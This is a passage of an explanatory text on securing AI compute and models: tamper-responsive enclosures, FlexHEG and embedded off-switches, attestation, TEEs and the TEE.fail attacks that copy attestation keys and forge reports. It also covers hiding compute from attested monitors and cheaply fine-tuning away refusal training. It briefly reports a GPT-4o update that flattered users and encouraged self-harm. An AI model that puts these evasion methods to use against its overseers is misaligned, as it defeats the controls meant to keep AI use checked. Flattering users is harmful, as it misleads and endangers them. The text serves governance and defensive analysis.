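A card like this could hold the decryption key for the weights on the sealed server, but weights in use are in the accelerator's memory, outside the card's mesh. An intruder who can read that memory doesn't need the key. The protected enclosure must therefore also surround the accelerator, or the accelerator must encrypt its own memory.

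### Enclosures that produce the key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a secret from small, accidental differences between manufactured objects. For example, no two enclosures have exactly the same pattern of capacitance in their mesh, even if the same machine made them. When the server starts, a circuit measures the mesh, computes a key from the result, and uses the key to decrypt the secrets stored inside. If someone has drilled through the enclosure, the measurement changes, the circuit computes the wrong key, and the secrets stay encrypted.

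This design needs no battery because there is no readable key to protect while the server is off. Capacitance varies a little with temperature and age, so the circuit must correct small differences to produce the same key each time the server starts. Too little correction locks out the legitimate user, but too much may leave a very small hole undetected.

Deriving the key may take seconds, but Petrie and Aarne want a response to intrusion within about a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which the circuit derives the key, then monitors continuously and deletes the key if the readings change. The scheme is also weak if the key protects only firmware, the low-level code that a chip needs to run. Every accelerator of a given model may need the same firmware, so one leaked copy, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could get all the devices with broken enclosures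 working again.

Many chips already contain PUFs made from ordinary memory cells. These give each chip its own secret, but they don't protect the rest of the device, because drilling through the server's case doesn't affect the memory cells.

### FlexHEG

The most detailed proposal for sealing AI accelerators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues give an overview in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), written for ARIA, a British research funding agency. They want rival states to be able to prove claims about their AI work without showing each other their models. For example, a state could prove that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation.

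Each accelerator sits in a secure enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor. In the stronger version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which can record and encrypt them and check them against agreed rules. It then signs a statement that the work complied. The design would be open for anyone to examine, and the processor is small enough that outsiders have some chance of checking it, unlike a whole accelerator. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and comparing their results by vote, so that one corrupt supplier can't decide the outcome.

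If the enclosure senses tampering, it wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. The owner of a wiped accelerator can no longer prove anything with it but can still use it, perhaps for work an agreement forbids. For commitments about future use, the enclosure therefore also has to destroy the accelerator. To do this, Petrie and Aarne consider a burst of high voltage from capacitors, which engineers could add to existing designs, and large numbers of tiny one-time switches, which the manufacturer would have to build into the chip. A more experimental idea is a thin layer of reactive material that burns out the circuits.

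Petrie and colleagues separate the parts that detect and respond to tampering from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely by taking over the processor. This partly meets one of the objections that Chinese regulators raised against American chips. But the same proposal lets the guarantee processor block the accelerator unless it receives a firmware update every few months, so whoever approves the updates can stop the chip by withholding one. Petrie and colleagues would give that power to a group of states if necessary, but a government outside the group would still have reason to object.

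### Embedded off-switches

An attacker has only one barrier to get through if the hardware is protected by a single enclosure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the protection across the accelerator itself in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's work, such as some additions or the routing of data.

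A block has a usage allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a large random number and sends it through the chip's owner to an authoriser, which might be a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with its private key. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring and increases the allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work. Each request contains a new random number, so an old licence can't be reused. The block stops without an outside signal, so a thief can't keep the chip working by hiding it in a shielded room.

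The blocks hold no secret, because the public key is public. An attacker has to alter them physically, and must do so without damaging the logic beside them. Suppose someone can neutralise a block safely 99.9% of the time and has to treat all 10,000. The chance of getting through the whole chip undamaged is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

About one chip in 22,000 would survive. The blocks also take up little room. Petrie estimates that each needs 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

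This calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat each block separately, the same assumption that made extra cameras look so useful in the vault. A design mistake in the block would appear in all 10,000 copies, and a thief who stole the authoriser's private key could issue valid licences without touching the chip. To address these problems, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, including some with different cryptography and some with none, and requiring several parties to sign. The size estimate of 40,000 transistors may also be too low. Ansari (2026), whose *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys 20 such mechanisms, thinks it will be tight once designers add defences against voltage disturbances and against attackers who infer secrets from power use.

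Off-switches make a chip tamper-resistant, but tampering may leave no mark, and the basic design doesn't respond when someone cuts into the chip. FlexHEG relies less on resistance and more on detecting tampering, with its defences concentrated in one sensitive wall. Ansari notes that this wall is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks but creates a single point of failure. Petrie allows for using both designs together.

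### What exists, and what heat prevents

Much of this technology exists in pieces.

| Design | Already built | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive module for keys | Certified products from IBM and Private Machines | The same protection around a leading AI accelerator |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that takes detailed power measurements | A complete device with guarantee processor, enclosure and tamper response |
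| Embedded off-switches | Compact circuits for checking signatures; Intel processors with features that a paid licence unlocks | An accelerator containing the blocks |

Ansari rates both FlexHEG and off-switches as requiring research and development, which on his scale means they are plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. Petrie and Aarne hoped FlexHEG devices would be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Ansari's rating, a year later, makes that look very unlikely for anything beyond a simple version.

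Much of the difficulty comes from heat. Most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small, cool chips, while an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A wall outside the cooler needs openings for air or liquid, and a probe might fit through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path through, or sealing a loop of liquid inside and passing its heat through the wall. Heat also makes tampering harder for sensors to detect, because an accelerator going from idle to full load warms its surroundings quickly, as a tool pressed against the case might.

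Sealing a whole server or rack saves design time, because the enclosure needn't fit closely around one model of chip. But a larger enclosure is more likely to need opening for repairs, which gives an intruder an opportunity. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a box with eight has about a 34% chance of needing repair that year, and a rack with 72 has over 97%. The operator can install spares inside and carry on after a few failures, but must then buy more chips than it uses. A larger enclosure also has more wall to inspect, and a single successful break exposes everything inside.

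A very small boundary adds overhead because all data crossing it must be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to other accelerators would take resources equal to 3% of the chip's computing power. If the main memory were also outside the boundary, encrypting the traffic to it would take about 11%. A key-storing card avoids most of this overhead because little data enters or leaves it.

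### Inspecting a sample

If tampering leaves marks, an inspector can learn a lot from a random sample of devices. Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 sealed accelerators and the operator has opened a share s of them. The chance that a random sample of n devices includes at least one opened device is approximately 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for several decoys.

If 1,000 of 100,000 devices (1%) have been opened, an inspector who samples 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only ten have been opened, the chance falls to about 3%, and the inspector would have to examine roughly 26,000 devices to raise it to 95%.

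Sampling therefore suits agreements about large amounts of computation. Someone who wants to train a forbidden model needs to open thousands of accelerators and is likely to be caught, but a thief who wants the weights needs to open only one server that holds a copy. A developer's plan to inspect a few hundred machines a year is close to useless against that thief, however good the seals are.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise the marks when they see them. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching the operator who opened 1,000 devices falls from 95% to 78%. If they recognise one in ten, it falls to 26%, and they would need a sample of about 3,000 to get back to 95%. The operator must also have no influence over which devices the inspector picks. Missing devices must count as suspicious, because otherwise the operator can report the opened ones as broken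 and scrapped.

### When the marks don't show

Studies of seals give little reason to assume that inspectors will notice tampering. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that its researchers had defeated every seal they examined, in times that ranged from three seconds to two hours and averaged four minutes. In most of the attacks, they opened the seal, closed it again and repaired any damage, which removed the evidence of tampering. Each additional dollar spent on a seal added less than one second to the time needed to defeat it. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) extended the laboratory's work to 198 further seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*.

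Petrie and Aarne accept that old seals can be beaten but think that doing so across a large part of a data centre would be hard to hide. At the Los Alamos average of four minutes each, one person could open and restore the seals on 1,000 devices in about 67 hours, which suggests that the labour alone wouldn't prevent large-scale tampering. This estimate leaves out the work inside each device and the time spent learning the method, and the seals in the study were not designed for accelerators. Still, most of the protection would have to come from cameras, guards and surprise visits.

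Tamper-resistant hardware has also disappointed. In *Tamper Resistance* (1996), Anderson and Kuhn described attacks on smart cards and other security processors used for pay television and electronic money. They concluded that "trusting tamper resistance is problematic" because attackers routinely broke smart cards. Even a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available turned out to be vulnerable. According to USENIX's *Tamper Resistance*, Kuhn explained when he presented the work that designers of cryptography usually assume attackers can't reach the keys or watch the computation, but a pay-TV company gives its hardware to the attackers. He sorted these attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations.

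The devices in that paper are 30 years old, and both attacks and defences have improved since. Petrie points out that the details on the newest chips are smaller than the most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. But O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and editing tools are getting cheaper, and that chip makers' own methods for diagnosing faults also help attackers. It is still true that one successful laboratory attack opens every device that contains the same secret, so giving each device its own secret forces the attacker to start again with the next one.

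All these defences start working only when somebody seals the enclosure, so they will also protect a component that a supplier or courier altered earlier. A PUF doesn't help, because it derives its key from the enclosure's initial state. Petrie and Aarne also warn that, in designs that add the guarantee processor after manufacture, someone may divert accelerators before it is installed. The inspector's list of 100,000 chips wouldn't include the diverted ones, so sampling from the list can't find them.

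Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If someone has hidden a flaw in the design, every chip contains it, so a sample of one is enough, unlike with broken seals. But it is hard to recognise a few altered transistors among 80 billion. O'Gara and colleagues observe that as chips grow more complex, attackers find it harder to locate the security features and defenders find it harder to locate what attackers have hidden. This is a good argument for keeping the guarantee processor small and regular, so that a photograph of it can be compared with the published design.

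### False trips

A false alarm from a misuse classifier wastes a reviewer's time. A false trip in a responsive enclosure may destroy a working accelerator. With N devices, a yearly chance f that any one trips falsely, and a loss C each time, the expected yearly cost is:

yearly cost = N × f × C

If an operator has 100,000 accelerators worth $40,000 each, and one in 1,000 trips falsely each year, it loses 100 accelerators a year, or $4 million. That is 0.1% of the accelerators' cost, well within the 1% to 2% increase that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would tolerate. If eight accelerators share an enclosure and the rate per enclosure is the same, the loss is still $4 million, because there are an eighth as many trips but each destroys eight accelerators. At a rate of one in 100, the loss is $40 million. False trips also interrupt work. Even 100 a year means one every three or four days,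 and O'Gara and colleagues warn that this could interfere with training on a large cluster.

The average does not reflect a more serious risk, which is that many enclosures could trigger at once. If a cooling system fails on a hot afternoon, every enclosure in the hall may record the same abnormal temperature and destroy its chips. With 10,000 accelerators in the hall, the loss could reach $400 million in a few minutes. An intruder who controlled the cooling might cause this deliberately. Keeping the tamper response off the network prevents a direct command to destroy the chips, but other people's equipment still controls the conditions that can trigger it.

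The designer can require two different sensors to detect tampering before anything irreversible happens. This greatly reduces false trips if the sensors fail for different reasons, but an attacker can then block the response by disabling one sensor. For security, Petrie and Aarne instead prefer a network of sensors that can each trigger the response alone. Ten such sensors, each with a false-trip rate of one in 1,000, would have a combined rate of about one in 100.

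A less drastic response greatly reduces the problem. If an abnormal temperature only erases the keys, the developer can send someone to examine the server and load new keys, so the operator loses a day of use but keeps the accelerator. This is the better choice for the sealed server, since the developer mainly wants to protect the weights. Permanent destruction makes sense only where the owner might otherwise keep using the chip in violation of an agreement, and even then the designer could reserve it for a broken mesh.

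### Making cheating cost more than compliance

Supporters of these mechanisms can grant that every device is breakable. What matters, on Ansari's account, is whether breaking it costs more than obeying the rules, and the answer depends on who is attacking. He divides adversaries into three tiers:

| Tier | Realistic attacks | What the hardware has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial companies avoiding fees or reporting | Mostly changes to firmware and workloads | Cheating costs more than compliance |
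| Well-funded groups outside government | Selected physical attacks, such as disturbing the voltage or measuring power use | Cheating costs more than compliance |
| States with chip laboratories | Editing circuits, taking chips apart, corrupting the supply chain | Inspectors can find evidence later |

The argument is easier to test with numbers. Let F be the cost of developing an attack, m the additional cost for each device, N the number of devices, p the chance of discovery and L the loss that follows discovery. Cheating for a gain G doesn't pay if:

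F + N × m + p × L > G

Suppose an attack costs $50 million to develop and $2,000 per accelerator, and a company caught cheating would lose $200 million. If the company opens 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, an inspection of 300 has a 95% chance of catching it, so the expected cost is about $242 million. Few companies could gain that much from 1,000 accelerators they might have rented legally. If it opens only ten, the chance of discovery falls to 3% and the expected cost to about $56 million. Ten accelerators can't do $56 million worth of computing, but a leading model's weights may well be worth that much to a competitor. The same hardware can therefore be secure enough to enforce a limit on training but too weak to protect the weights.

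Most of the cost in this example is the cost of getting caught. Resistance contributes mainly through F and m, and F matters less as the attack spreads to more devices. The attack costs $52,000 per device across 1,000 devices, but $2,500 across 100,000. Defenders can keep the cost per device high by giving each device its own secrets and by varying the designs. O'Gara and colleagues add that operators replace accelerators every few years, which forces attackers to start again if each generation fixes the weaknesses of the last. The weak point in all such estimates is m. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break today's best enclosures, and say that the cost of breaking each additional device is hard to estimate. Petrie designed the off-switches mainly against a secret non-state project with $1 billion to spend on unlocking at least 10,000 chips, which allows up to $100,000 per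 chip.

Ansari applies a different standard to states, for which it is enough if an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also argues that even a very capable government couldn't edit thousands of chips one by one. This reasoning covers covert tampering and large-scale tampering, and it is reasonable for a government that wants to stay in an agreement and fears exposure.

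This calculation stops working for a government that no longer cares about exposure. Such a government can refuse entry to inspectors. p × L is then only the penalty other countries are willing to impose, while G may be a military advantage whose value nobody can estimate. The only remaining protection is the enclosure's own response, and the government has laboratories, plenty of time and as many devices to practise on as it owns. The calculation also fails, for a different reason, against a state that corrupts the supply chain, which Ansari considers the more serious threat. Such a state pays once to alter an entire production run, and every seal stays intact.

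## Attestation: when a chip reports on its own state

An intact seal doesn't show what software is running behind it. The model's developer can't look inside the sealed server in another company's data centre, so it requests an attestation from the server before releasing the key to the model's weights. An attestation is a device's signed statement of what hardware it has and what software it is running. Inspectors could also request attestations to check that a data centre runs only approved software.

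### From start-up to signed report

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how a server starts in stages. A small program in the chip's read-only memory loads the firmware, which loads the bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The application, such as the program that runs a language model, starts last.

In a measured start-up, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a register, a small store in the hardware. Let Sᵢ be the code of stage i, H the hash procedure, and ‖ the joining of two values end to end. The register then changes from Rᵢ₋₁ to Rᵢ as follows:

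Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Sᵢ))

Software can extend the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. If an intruder has altered the kernel, the bootloader hashes the altered version before running it, so the evidence is already in the register when that kernel takes control, and the kernel can't remove it. Measurement only records the change. A separate feature, secure boot, stops the altered kernel from running by refusing to run any stage without a valid signature. Nothing measures the program in read-only memory, so that program is part of the root of trust, whose correct behaviour everyone has to assume.

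To request a report, the developer sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip signs the nonce and the register's value with a private attestation key. The developer then checks the signature through a chain of certificates. The chip maker's root key signs the certificate for a key unique to that chip, and the chip's key signs the certificate for the attestation key. The developer also compares the register's value with the value the correct software should produce.

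As with the off-switch licences, the fresh number prevents the server's owner from reusing an old report. The report can also include a public key that the measured software has just created. The developer uses this public key to encrypt the weights' decryption key, so that only the measured software can read it.

### What a TEE adds

Measured start-up doesn't stop the server's owner from reading its memory afterwards. Cloud companies run a program called a hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual machines, and an ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of all of them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by encrypting data in memory and keeping the keys where no software can read them. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data. A cloud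 company can run the chip without seeing the customer's data if the chip maker has secured the chip properly.

Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects a single application, which programmers have to write specially for it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a developer can use ordinary software. In both designs, the server's owner can still see which memory locations the processor uses and can switch the server off.

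A TEE also protects data only while the data is inside it. In Gloria Z's example, someone runs a personal AI assistant in a TEE on Amazon's cloud, and the assistant sends prompts to Anthropic's Claude. Amazon can't read the prompts, but Anthropic can, because its model runs outside that TEE.

### How a GPU relies on the processor beside it

A leading model needs several GPUs, each with its own memory outside the main processor's TEE. In the first versions of TDX, outside devices could not read the protected memory. The virtual machine had to encrypt its data and copy it into a shared buffer, and the device then copied it from there (Intel, 2024). A newer feature, TDX Connect, lets approved devices access the protected memory directly, which saves time.

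Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own signing key and measured firmware. A start-up program in the protected virtual machine requests the GPU's report and can attach it to the processor's report for the customer. The processor and GPU then encrypt the traffic between them. The customer relies on the software in the processor's TEE to check the right GPU and send the work to it. If that software isn't running in a TEE, the customer can learn little from a genuine GPU report about where the work is going.

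### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that somebody able to use the signing key signed the report's values after the verifier chose the nonce. Intel goes further, describing attestation as providing the identity of the software and an assessment of possible tampering with it. The verifier needs further assumptions to conclude that the machine behaves as described.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
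|---|---|
| Only the genuine chip can use the key | Somebody copies the key, or the maker certifies a false one |
| The parts that measure and sign work correctly | A firmware flaw lets software falsify its measurement |
| The measurement covers everything that affects behaviour | A setting outside the hash switches off a safety filter |
| The software stays as it was at start-up | An intruder takes over the kernel later |
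| The measured program does what the verifier wants | It contains a mistake, or differs from the source code the verifier read |
| Nobody interferes with the hardware | The owner attaches equipment to the server |
| Nothing important runs outside the measured software | A second virtual machine runs a forbidden model |

Gloria Z thinks an incomplete measurement may be the most likely failure, and cites the security firm Trail of Bits, which emphasised it in an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. Measurements of model weights can also be incomplete. If the server hashes the weights before converting them to a more compact form, the hash doesn't cover changes made during the conversion.

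*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at Ritual, which builds a blockchain using TEEs, describes a case on Google's cloud. The host supplies tables that describe the hardware to the protected machine. These tables can contain code, which the machine's kernel runs. Google signed reference values for its firmware but not for the tables, so a customer could confirm that the firmware was genuine and still miss malicious code in a table.

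### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can copy attestation keys. They recorded the encrypted traffic between the server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

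The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, which means the same data and key always give the same encrypted result. Suppose a memory location holds a medical test result, either positive or negative. An observer who can't decrypt it can still see whether it changes, and once they learn what one encrypted value means, they can recognise it every time it returns. Programs that use a secret key also read and write values that depend on that key, so observing enough repetitions can reveal the key.

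*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* contrasts deterministic encryption with probabilistic encryption, in which the same data can produce many different encrypted results. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. The server version supports up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues regard its weaker encryption as a trade-off for that increase.

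The researchers extracted the SGX and TDX attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, so they could sign reports for software that had never run in a TEE. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The AMD system included a new feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the feature doesn't hide the traffic from equipment attached to the memory.

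The researchers defeated the GPU's protection without copying a key from it. They used a forged Intel report to claim that their software was running in a TEE, and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then passed Nvidia's check while running two applications, including an interface to a language model, without any TEE protection.

Two related attacks on SGX had appeared shortly before, both on servers with an older type of memory. Intel says WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only read the encrypted memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory accesses so the attacker could read and change protected data.

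The signed report was supposed to stop the sealed server's owner from getting the key to the weights after changing the software. If the server uses one of the affected processors, the owner can copy the processor's attestation key, forge the report the developer expects and receive the key to the weights. The check still works against an intruder who changes the software over the network and never touches the machine.

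### The makers' reply

AMD and Intel replied that they had never promised to stop this kind of attack. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and could point to a 2021 publication explaining that its memory encryption gave limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against attackers with physical access.

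Intel's description of TDX was less clear. Intel's white paper claimed that TDX strengthened the defence against "limited forms of attacks that use physical access to the platform memory", such as capturing and modifying memory contents. It excluded replay, in which an attacker puts old memory contents back. A customer could reasonably have read this as a promise of some protection against anyone who records memory traffic.

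The reply is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. An outsider would have to get past armed guards and biometric checks to attach anything to a machine in one of Google's data centres. The bank mainly has to worry about hackers and dishonest administrators who attack over the network, and TEEs were built to protect against them.

But sometimes the verifier wants to check the operator of the machine. The developer of the sealed server does, and so does an inspector checking a state's data centres under a treaty. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain applications use TEEs so that their users don't have to trust the operator. An operator who wants to deceive the verifier can open the server without getting past any guards, because the guards work for the operator. The makers have therefore excluded the attack that matters most to these verifiers,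 a physical attack by the operator.

Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected. An ordinary report doesn't contain that information. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, somebody could run Google's published firmware on their own TDX machine and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

### What changed in 2026

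Chips already in use remain vulnerable. Intel told the researchers that an update to the processor's internal code, or microcode, couldn't replace the memory encryption. Some newer Intel processors can check the integrity of memory contents, which gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. These checks don't stop WireTap and TEE.fail, which only had to read the traffic. A real repair would require new hardware that encrypts large memories probabilistically without slowing them down too much, which Chuang and colleagues consider a problem for further research.

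Attackers can exploit another weakness without physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) responds to a report by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from protected virtual machines. The host observes shared parts of the processor, such as the cache, and works out which memory locations a program uses. Intel says programmers can prevent this by writing software whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. This protects customers whose programmers follow the advice, but the attestation report doesn't show whether they did.

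The main response to the physical attacks has been to identify who has the machine. In July 2026, three Intel engineers published a draft standard for a platform ownership endorsement, a signed statement that a particular attested machine belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). They acknowledge that a customer can't tell from attestation alone whether the cloud company that claims to host their work really operates the machine. Intel has released tools for making and checking these endorsements.

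Blockchain networks reacted sooner. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled which operators could join or began to do so afterwards, instead of admitting anyone with a valid report.

### One copied key and many honest reports

A forged report signed with a copied key passes the same checks as an honest one. The TEE.fail forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust level. If a verifier knows that somebody has copied a key but not which one, it has reason to doubt every report from any chip whose key could have been copied. Honest operators can't clear themselves by sending more reports, because a forger could send those too.

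An operator can also use one copied key to fake many machines. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 servers but only one has a working TEE. With the key from that server, the operator can sign reports for all 1,000. A verifier can catch this by checking the chip identity in the Intel-signed certificate, because the same identity would appear 1,000 times. The operator would then have to copy a key from each server. The Ritual engineer puts the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes, so 1,000 servers would take about 250 hours. Breaking each further device takes little effort, so an inspector can't rely on that effort to deter an operator with a strong motive.

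The damage is greater when many machines hold the same secret. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts confidential, gave every participating machine the same master key. The WireTap researchers joined its test network with a forged report and received that key. The TEE.fail researchers got it by attacking one machine's TEE directly, without a copied attestation key. In either case, one compromised machine was enough to expose data handled by all the others.

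A developer who puts the same weights on many companies' servers takes the same risk. If each of five operators has an independent 10% chance of extracting the weights, the formula used earlier for several decoys gives about a 41% chance that at least one does. However, spreading work among companies in several countries makes altered results easier to detect. If all five operators run the same calculation and the developer compares the results, a false answer passes unnoticed only if all five cheat in the same way. If each has an independent 10% chance of cheating, the chance of that is at most 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

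### Revocation, controlled premises and inspection

The maker can revoke a copied key by declaring its certificate invalid. Verifiers who check for revocations then reject every report signed with that key, including the genuine chip's, so the chip needs new keys before they will accept its reports again. Revocation helps only after somebody discovers the copying, which may never happen, because an owner who copies a key can leave the server running normally.

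Chip makers handle software flaws better than physical attacks. When they fix a software flaw, they publish an update, and verifiers stop accepting reports from machines that run the old version. After a physical attack, verifiers have no outdated version to reject, and the owner can extract a replacement key the same way as the first.

On Intel's servers, an operator can do a factory reset, which creates a new machine identity and new keys. This is useful if somebody might have copied the old keys before the server reached its present site. Elod raised this problem on Intel's user forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, noting that an attacker could steal the key from a second-hand processor months or years before the operator installed it. Elod asked whether an operator could combine new keys with an audit and a locked enclosure. The inspector should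 first check the server for added equipment, then watch the reset, and then seal the server. If the reset comes first, somebody may copy the new keys before the seal goes on.

The inspector also needs a list of the chips that have been through this process, or the operator can answer from an unsealed machine elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues describe such a list, limited to chips known to be in secure places, as a stricter alternative to checking that a chip is in a trusted cloud. The location checks described earlier don't help by themselves, because they also fail once someone copies the key.

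A platform ownership endorsement can serve as an entry in the list, but it is only as trustworthy as the person who signs it. An operator's own statement that its premises are secure is of little use to someone who suspects the operator. The Intel draft allows a party other than the owner to sign, so an inspector could sign after a visit. Proof of Cloud, an alliance formed in response to the attacks, already uses human witnesses to confirm that particular machines are under a named provider's control. The visits are slow because witnesses have to verify each processor.

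These statements can also go out of date. The Intel draft has no method for revoking a single endorsement, and its generator makes each one valid for five years by default. If a thief takes a server in the second year, its endorsement may remain valid for another three. A factory reset would cancel it, but the thief has no reason to perform one. The issuer can revoke the certificate behind a whole batch of endorsements, but this also invalidates the endorsements of machines that were not stolen. Smaller batches and shorter lifetimes reduce this problem but create more administrative work.

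Controlled premises may not protect a customer from a government, which can legally compel a cloud company to cooperate, sometimes without letting it tell the customer. The survey counts over 11,000 US national security letters in 2023. These are demands for records that can include such a gag order. The engineer also suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for every processor they sell, and a government might demand those keys too. That is speculation, but an inspector from a rival state would need some reason to rule it out.

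### Monitoring without reading every conversation

Despite these weaknesses, TEEs may offer a way to monitor AI use without mass surveillance. Gloria Z argues that a regulator can guard against misuse without collecting everyone's conversations. It can require every request to pass through a fixed sequence of programs that checks the user's permission, runs safety classifiers and records how much computation the request used. The TEE attests that this software is running unaltered. An auditor examines the code and the attestation without seeing what users wrote.

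Flagged conversations could go to a second private system, which would decide what to do about them under its own published rules. The same method could let outsiders check a government's use of AI for surveillance. Purely cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer already exist, but they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

Commercial demand is an important part of the argument. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil have published designs for AI services in which the company can't read users' data. These companies have to solve many of the problems an auditor would face, such as letting outsiders confirm that the running program matches the published code. An auditor could build on systems that companies have paid for. Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from making these systems strong enough to resist a government, so that protection would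 probably need other funding.

Keeping people out also makes false alarms harder to correct. Most alarms are false when misuse is rare, as the figures on misuse scores showed, and operators use human reviewers to clear innocent users. If nobody may read a flagged conversation, the second system has to do that alone, and a user it wrongly blocks can appeal only by agreeing to show the conversation.

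For a private chat service, current TEEs give users fairly good evidence, since the provider has a reputation to lose and a separate cloud company may control the premises. A treaty between rival states needs much stronger evidence. Gloria Z considers physical and software attacks on TEEs serious but fixable, and thinks the hardest problem is that a few companies create and certify all the keys. Anyone with access to those companies' certifying keys could produce valid reports without owning a chip. She favours chips with published designs, such as those from OpenTitan and Caliptra, although publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it.

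An attested monitor also covers only its own virtual machine. The hypervisor can start a second one without the monitor, and neither can see the other. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and its operator secretly uses 1% of that capacity:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 1% = 10¹⁷ calculations a second

At that rate, the hidden work reaches 10²⁴ calculations in about 116 days, even if every attested monitor in the building sends correct reports. That number of calculations is the strict threshold in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Gloria Z was a fellow when she wrote her analysis.

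To find the missing 1%, an auditor would have to account for all the computation in the building. Gloria Z suggests measuring power and network traffic, repeating a random sample of the declared work, and sending each GPU surprise calculations that it can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. An operator hiding computation would then have to keep several kinds of false records consistent. She considers this accounting an unsolved problem even for a single known data centre.

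## Safeguards trained into model weights

An attestation can show which weights a server has loaded, but neither it nor the sealed server's other defences protect a copy on someone else's machine. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, and anyone who downloads it can leave out any filter supplied with it. The only safeguards that come with every copy are those trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights file can change these too, because they are stored as numbers in it.

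### What resistance means here

Developers usually teach a model to refuse late in its training, when it already knows a great deal. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or continue its training on other examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several experiments that undid refusal training this way. One removed it from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computation, and another needed only about 100 examples. Harmless examples can weaken refusals too, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may damage a safeguard without noticing.

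Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Developers can only hope to make this sufficiently burdensome. Tamper resistance is therefore the amount of data, computation and skill that someone needs to restore an ability that the developer removed or blocked. Researchers often report only the number of fine-tuning steps that a safeguard withstands, which is one part of this burden. In each step, the training program processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly.

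A safeguard trained into model weights has no sensor or alarm. Tampering happens on the tamperer's own computer, so the developer never finds out. After a failed attempt, the tamperer can delete the spoiled copy and start again from the original file. By contrast, an intruder who drills into a tamper-responsive enclosure can't try again, because the enclosure erases its keys.

The developer can't repair a weakness in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month.

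### Training against simulated tampering

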